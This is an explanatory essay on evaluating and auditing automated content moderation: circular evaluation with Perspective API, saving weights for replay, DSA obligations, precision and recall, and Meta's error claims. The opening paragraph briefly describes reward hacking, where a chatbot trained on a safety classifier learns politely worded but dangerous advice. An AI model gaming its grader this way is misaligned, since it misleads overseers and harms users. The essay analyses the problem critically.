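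Training a chatbot to get good scores from a safety classifier can favor wording that the classifier misjudges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a harmless example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, if a safety classifier associates polite wording with harmlessness, training a chatbot on its scores could produce politely worded but dangerous advice.

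### When one tool labels, filters and grades

Testing that chatbot with the same classifier would not reveal the problem. This is circular evaluation, in which one tool both shapes and grades a system, so the system scores well for copying the tool's mistakes.

Hartmann and colleagues found this pattern throughout research that used Perspective API. Developers and researchers filtered or labelled their training data with its scores, then measured the results with Perspective or with benchmarks that Perspective had labelled. Of the 241 papers in the survey, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

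Suppose a tool examines 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are toxic. It flags 80 of the toxic sentences and 90 harmless ones, many in a dialect it misclassifies. A developer deletes the 170 flagged sentences and trains a model on the remaining 830.

| What one measures | According to the tool | According to careful annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences left in the training data | 0% | 2.4% |
| Precision of a classifier that copies the tool | 100% | 47% |
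| Recall of that classifier | 100% | 80% |

When the same tool filters a model's training data and later tests the model, the test misses the tool's own errors. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective flags African American English and posts by LGBTQ+ people too often. Filtering with it leaves the model less text from which to learn the dialect, and a toxicity score doesn't measure that loss. Hartmann and colleagues also cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. With a threshold of 0.7, a filter would delete the English insult and keep the Hindi one, and a later test with the same threshold would rate the model as harmless when it used the Hindi word.

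The remedy is to grade a system with something that wasn't used to build it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or else well-calibrated classifiers that anyone can download and inspect, with their results reported alongside human labels. A language model from another company is more independent than the original tool, but not fully, because different models can make the same mistake where the written rules leave a gap.

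This problem could also affect platforms' own statistics. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use AI to help measure prevalence as well as to enforce its rules. If the same model did both, it would also fail to count most of the violations it failed to remove, and measured prevalence could approach zero while users still saw violations. Pinterest's practice of having people check a random sample of each day's labels guards against this, if they do not see the model's answer first.

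### When a proxy beats a stale label

Operators can reasonably reply that careful labels can be wrong too, and that when harm changes quickly, a biased signal from today may be better than an accurate label from last year. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) notes that a word that was harmless yesterday may be a slur tomorrow. Users report millions of items a week, and Facebook uses these reports to see what is happening on the platform and refine its policies. A second metric or a holdout group cannot respond to such changes as quickly as user reports can.

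Suppose an ordinary word becomes an insult overnight. Each day, 1,000 posts use it as an insult and 1,000 use it in its old sense. The existing classifier catches 100 of the insults and flags none of the harmless posts. User reports rise sharply on the first day, but the next scheduled relabelling is two weeks away. The operator could wait until then, demote every post containing the word from the second day, or have annotators label the reported posts and a random sample of other posts containing the word. Assume that the last option puts a retrained classifier into use on the third day, and that it catches 80% of the insults and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts.

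| Response | Insults missed in 14 days | Harmless posts demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the scheduled relabelling | 12,600 | 0 |
| Demote every post with the word | 900 | 13,000 |
| Use the reports to decide what to label | 4,200 | 600 |

Waiting for good labels is a bad choice here, so the operators are right that a proxy can be worth acting on. Demoting everything might be justified for a few days if the word were a call to violence. For most insults, it is better to use the reports to prioritize what annotators review and have the annotators assign the label. This keeps most of the speed without training the classifier to reduce the number of reports.

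Meta lists a fall in user reports of high-profile impersonation among the successes of its new AI systems. Reports may well have fallen because the systems removed fake accounts before anyone noticed them. But if the number of reports later becomes a target that managers use to choose between systems, they will also favour any change that makes reporting harder. They will then need a random sample of accounts to tell whether reports fell because there were fewer fake accounts or because reporting became harder.

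## Keeping decisions auditable while labels and weights change

A system that updates its weights every five minutes, as Meta's bandit did, would change them 864 times between removing a post on Monday and receiving its author's complaint at the same time on Thursday. If the operator kept only the latest weights, nobody could work out why the system removed the post.

A moderation decision is auditable if an outsider can learn which rule, model, weights and threshold produced it, and can rerun it and get the same result. The outsider might be a regulator, a court or a researcher who has agreed to confidentiality, so the operator doesn't have to publish its weights. Publishing them would help spammers stay just below the threshold. An auditable decision can still be wrong, but people can trace the mistake to the rule, the labels, the score or the weights.

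### What the operator has to save

| Part of the record | What the operator saves | What an auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The version in force at the time | Whether the post broke the rule then |
| Labels | The version of the label set behind the classifier | Whether the classifier learned an outdated rule or meaning |
| Model | The exact version, and the prompt if it is a language model | Whether the same text would get the same score again |
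| Input | The text and context that the model received | Whether the model read the disputed passage |
| Weights and threshold | Their values at that minute | Why this score led to removal |
| Feedback | The reviews or complaints behind the weights | Whether faulty feedback tipped the decision |
| Human involvement | Who decided, and what that person saw | Whether anyone actually judged the post |

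Auditors can easily overlook how much of a text the model received. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each text, and its published documentation did not mention this. An auditor who read a long comment in full might attribute its score to a sentence that the model never received.

### One removal under two sets of weights

Suppose a woman's post quotes an insult that a stranger sent her and asks people to stop using it. The operator removes any post whose highest weighted score reaches 2.50. On Monday the hate speech model scores her post 0.90. The model's weight is 3.00, so the weighted score is 2.70 and the operator removes the post. By Thursday the weight has fallen to 2.60, so the same post would get a weighted score of 2.34 and stay up.

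The replay with Monday's weight shows that the operator applied its settings correctly. The replay with Thursday's weight shows that the removal depended on a setting that the operator has since changed. Neither replay shows whether the post broke the rule, so a person still has to check it against Monday's policy. If the operator had saved only Thursday's settings, the person handling the complaint would see a score of 2.34 and might blame the classifier, although the classifier's own score never changed.

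This replay matters to other people too. Under Monday's weight, the system removed every post that the hate speech model scored at about 0.83 or higher, but Thursday's weight raised that threshold to about 0.96. If the operator concludes that the old weight was too high, it should recheck all the posts that scored between the two thresholds, including those whose authors never complained.

Explaining why the weight was 3.00 requires more data. Meta's bandit stored two running sums for each weight, which are enough to reproduce the weight but not to trace it to particular reviews. Suppose the sums were 735 and 245, so the weight was 735 / 245 = 3.00. The operator later discovers that a badly briefed team gave a severity of 4 to 40 harmless posts, each with a score of 0.9. Those reviews added 40 × 0.9 × 4 = 144 to the first sum. With the correct severity of zero, the weight would have been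 591 / 245 = 2.41 and the woman's post would have scored 2.17. The 40 faulty reviews therefore caused the removal, but the operator can find this out only if it saved each review and recorded which team made it.

### Which classifier was responsible

Because this system acts on the highest weighted score, the record lists the hate speech model as responsible. This explanation is simple but can mislead when two models nearly tie. If a harassment model's weighted score for the post had been 2.69, the system would still have acted on the post with the hate speech model switched off. The operator should therefore save every score. Knowing which model was responsible also doesn't explain why it gave the post 0.90.

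A blended score is harder to explain. Suppose another operator adds the weighted scores and removes a post when the total reaches 3.50. A post gets 2.70 for hate speech, 0.90 for nudity and 0.48 for spam, for a total of 4.08. Without the hate speech score the total would be 1.38, and without the nudity score it would be 3.18, so the removal depended on both scores. The operator can say that the hate speech score contributed 66% of the total, but it can't name one model as the cause.

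Even such percentages become unreliable if a single network combines the signals in a more complicated way. If the network reacts only when a certain emoji appears in a discussion of football, taking out either the emoji or the football removes the whole effect, so each seems fully responsible. Blending the signals may still be worthwhile, because it uses independent evidence that taking the maximum score ignores.

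A language model can explain how a post breaks a rule, which gives the post's author something to dispute and lets a reviewer check the argument against the policy. But the model generates this explanation like any other text, and the explanation may not describe what led to the verdict. If the model writes its verdict first, the explanation that follows cannot have caused it.

An auditor can test a model's stated reason for flagging a post by changing the post and running it again. If the stated reason is a quoted insult, the auditor replaces the insult with a neutral word. If the model still flags the post, the insult was not necessary for the verdict. The auditor can also keep the insult and rewrite the rest of the post from dialect into standard English. If the model then stops flagging the post, the dialect affected the verdict, even if the stated reason didn't mention it. The auditor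 should run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

These tests need the model that made the decision. Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark (heise, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, 2026, summarising Financial Times reporting). Running a post through Muse Spark cannot explain why Gemini removed it. The prompt matters just as much for guard models that take a written policy as input. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

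### Frequent updates, reproducibility and privacy

Decisions can remain reproducible even when weights change often. Saving 1,000 eight-byte weights every five minutes takes about 840 megabytes a year. Saved copies of language models need far more space, and an operator that rents a model may lose access when the supplier withdraws it.

Testing is the harder problem, because nobody can check a set of weights against a careful sample of labels in the five minutes before the next set replaces it. Two people who post the same sentence ten minutes apart may also get different decisions, even if the operator keeps perfect records of both.

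An operator could reduce this problem by using separate weights for review and automatic removal. Weights that change every five minutes can order the review queue, where a mistake mostly means that a post waits longer. Automatic removals can use a dated set of weights that the operator has tested and changes perhaps once a week. They would respond more slowly to new slang, but reviewers could still remove the worst posts in the meantime.

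Privacy limits what the record can include, because a complete log contains posts people have deleted, private messages, and the names of those who reported them. Hartmann and colleagues found the same conflict in their proposals for better tools. Taking the sender, the target and the earlier conversation into account requires more personal data, as does publishing details about annotators. Their archive of Perspective scores includes identifiers for the texts but not the texts themselves. This protects the writers, but nobody can use the archive to rescore a post once the platform has deleted it.

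As a compromise, the operator could keep the full record for a limited time and give access only to people who handle complaints or audits. After that, it could keep only the scores, the version numbers and a keyed fingerprint of the text, which is a code computed from the text and a secret key. If the author later supplied a copy, an auditor could check whether it was the text the system had judged.

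### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 17, 2024. If the woman in the example lives in the EU, Article 17 entitles her to a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect. The statement has to cover

- what the platform did, and for how long and in which countries
- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a report
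- whether software found the post or took the decision
- the law or platform rule that the post broke, and why
- how she can contest the decision.

The list in Article 17 does not include the score, the weights, the threshold or the model version, so a platform can comply with the article without making the decision auditable in the sense used here.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a moderation decision, free of charge. People whose reports the platform rejected can complain too. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means. A system that changes its weights every five minutes would produce about 53,000 sets of weights in six months, and the platform would need to keep all of them to be able to replay any disputed decision.

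Camille Hanson's case shows why the record should state whether a person reviewed an appeal. Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, describes the appeal as automated. An appeal that no qualified person supervised would be hard to reconcile with Article 20. In the same month, however, Meta promised in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. Only a record of who handled Hanson's appeal could show whether a person took part.

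Articles 15 and 24 require platforms to report to the public. Under Article 24, platforms send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Outsiders can use it to count removals by rule and by type of automation, but they can't rerun a decision because the database doesn't contain the posts. Article 24 also requires figures on disputes that went to outside settlement bodies and on suspended accounts. Under Article 15, platforms publish at least once a year how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. They must also publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

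A Commission regulation of November 2024 introduced a common template for these reports, and platforms have had to collect data for it since July 2025. The template has made the reports look more alike, but the meaning of "accuracy" is still unsettled.

### Accuracy, precision and recall in a public report

Taken literally, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2024), Wei, Zufall and Jia show that a poor filter can still score high on this measure. They applied a filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords to 1.7 million comments on news sites, 5.9% of which were toxic. It removed about 57,000 comments with 58% precision and 33% recall, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%. A filter that removed nothing would have reached about 94%.

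Wei and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should read "accuracy" as precision and recall. Their legal argument is that the EU's AI Act also uses the word, and its drafting drew on expert guidelines with a footnote saying that accuracy may not be the most appropriate measure. They also argue from fundamental rights, since a platform removes much lawful speech when precision is low and leaves much illegal discrimination in place when recall is low. This reading is sensible, but the law does not oblige platforms to adopt it.

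To make recall cheaper to measure, Wei and colleagues use stratified sampling. A classifier sorts the visible posts into bins by score, annotators label a random sample from each bin, and the researchers combine the results according to the size of the bins:

share of visible posts that are violations = Σ (N_b / N) × p_b,

where bin b holds N_b of the N visible posts and p_b is the share of violations in its sample. Suppose 80,000 posts are in a low-score bin with 1% violations and 20,000 in a high-score bin with 10%. The platform then missed 800 + 2,000 = 2,800 violations. If it correctly removed 1,400 others, its recall is 1,400 / 4,200, or 33%.

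The method needs fewer labels because it labels more posts where the outcome is less certain. In this example, the best allocation of 1,000 labels puts about 430 in the high-score bin, which holds only a fifth of the posts. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 1,400 posts drawn at random. Nobody knows the shares in advance, so Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample in each bin and use the results to allocate the remaining labels. As with Pinterest's daily samples, a poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate.

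In a test on personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022, the method needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling. In r/politics, an estimated 7.0% of visible comments were attacks, and moderators had removed a number of comments equal to 0.77% of the visible ones. Their recall, the share of all attacks they removed, was therefore at most 9.9%, compared with at most 83.6% in r/legaladvice.

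These are upper limits because Wei and colleagues could not see the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly removed attack. In r/legaladvice, moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only one in ten removals there was a personal attack, recall would be about 34%. A platform could avoid this problem by using its own removal records. It could also separate automated removals from human ones, which the researchers could not do.

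Even a careful recall estimate depends on whose labels count and which posts are included. A platform could measure recall on all visible posts or only on those users reported, and judge them against national law or its own rules. If it changes a rule during the reporting period, it also has to say which version the annotators used. A report that gives recall without these details is not much easier to check than one that gives accuracy.

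### Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes

The same questions apply to Meta's claim that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. According to Harrison Dupré, the employees who complained to the Guardian about wrongful removals also said that some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size, and that it had become much harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake.

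A test like Meta's counts any disagreement with a reference label as a mistake. Meta has said it compares the models with its most experienced reviewers, but the 13% figure came without the labels or any measure of how often other experts would agree with them. According to heise, Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past appeal decisions, so the test may be partly circular if similar reviewers set the reference labels.

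The figures below are invented. Suppose the test has 1,000 posts and the reference label is wrong for 50 of them, perhaps because the experts misread a dialect.

| | Human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the reference | 100 | 87 |
| Disagreements where the reference is wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Mistakes on the other 950 posts | 70 | 82 |
| Mistakes on the 50 mislabelled posts | 20 | 45 |
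| All real mistakes | 90 | 127 |

The model actually makes 41% more mistakes, but appears to make 13% fewer when measured against the reference. Nothing published shows that Meta's labels have this fault. To rule it out, people outside Meta would have to label a random sample of the test posts without seeing anyone else's answers.

An average can also hide large differences between languages. If human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 in widely spoken languages and 10 in others, and the models cut the first number to 72 but raise the second to 15, mistakes fall by 13% overall but rise by half in the less widely spoken languages. That would fit both Meta's figure and the employees' account. In its March announcement, Meta promised to cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. Meta also reported over 60% fewer mistakes about adult sexual solicitation,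 so results probably differ a lot between types of violation too.

It also matters whether "13% fewer" refers to the rate of mistakes or the total number. If the models' error rate is 13% lower but they make twice as many decisions, they will make 74% more mistakes.

The date of the test and the version of the model are unclear as well. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* (2026) dates the tests to the period since March. Meta gave the same two figures in June, July and November, when it attributed them to its "latest tests". Nobody outside the company can tell whether the results stayed the same through a change of models or Meta was repeating an old result. Outsiders also can't verify Meta's reply to the New York Times that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, which an audit record would settle in minutes.

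The employees' account has different weaknesses, because interviews cannot produce an error rate and staff may mostly hear about the cases that went wrong. But employees can notice what happens after a mistake, which Meta's test leaves out. For example, if humans made 100 mistakes and corrected 40 on appeal, 60 remained. If the models make 87 and the smaller teams correct 20, 67 remain. According to heise, employees also complained that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies.

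The Oversight Board has been asking for more openness about such systems. It warned that automation amplifies human error through biases in the training data and system design (Oversight Board, 2024). Its co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, want companies to explain how they align language models with human rights standards, and call for independent oversight whether people or machines moderate. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (Oversight Board, 2026), published on October 1, announced research to guide the industry on using these models. For Meta's claim, the most useful guidance would be a duty to publish the results by language and violation type, along with the origin of the reference labels.

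### Requirements for shared measuring tools

Outside auditors also need measuring tools that will not change or disappear during an audit. Hartmann and colleagues, who did not build Perspective, propose ten requirements for its successors, based on what went wrong with it.

| Requirement | What the people behind the tool should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind each result, and give every version a name that others can cite |
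| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being reliable |
| Context | Let it take account of who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Base the score on how far people agree, not on the model's confidence |
| Languages | Test each language and publish its results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any one vendor and separate from the systems it evaluates |
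| Transparency | Open the model, training data and annotation instructions to outside auditors |
| Legitimacy | Define harm together with the affected communities and keep their disagreements visible |
| Accountability | Have outsiders audit the tool continuously, and publish the findings and repairs |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service |

The context requirement would help people like the woman who quoted an insult in order to object to it, because a tool given only her sentence can't easily distinguish it from an attack. The uncertainty requirement addresses the way Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores, using a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic, a far higher share than on a real service.

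Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that meets both the first and second requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, inherited Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Other fields offer better examples. In a widely used open-source framework for testing language models, each test has a version number that contributors raise whenever a change affects results. Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began inside Meta, moved to the nonprofit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing.

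A fixed version of a classifier will miss new slurs as it ages. Its makers could keep it available alongside the new version and publish both sets of scores for the same texts, so that researchers can separate a change in the tool from a change in what people write. Anyone who can download a classifier can reword a post until it passes, so an open tool is safer for measuring a platform's results than for deciding what the platform removes.

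Hartmann and colleagues have not tested their requirements on a working tool or estimated what one would cost. They also know of no lasting way to fund one. Research grants run out after a few years, but somebody has to keep checking the tool against current language for as long as people rely on it.
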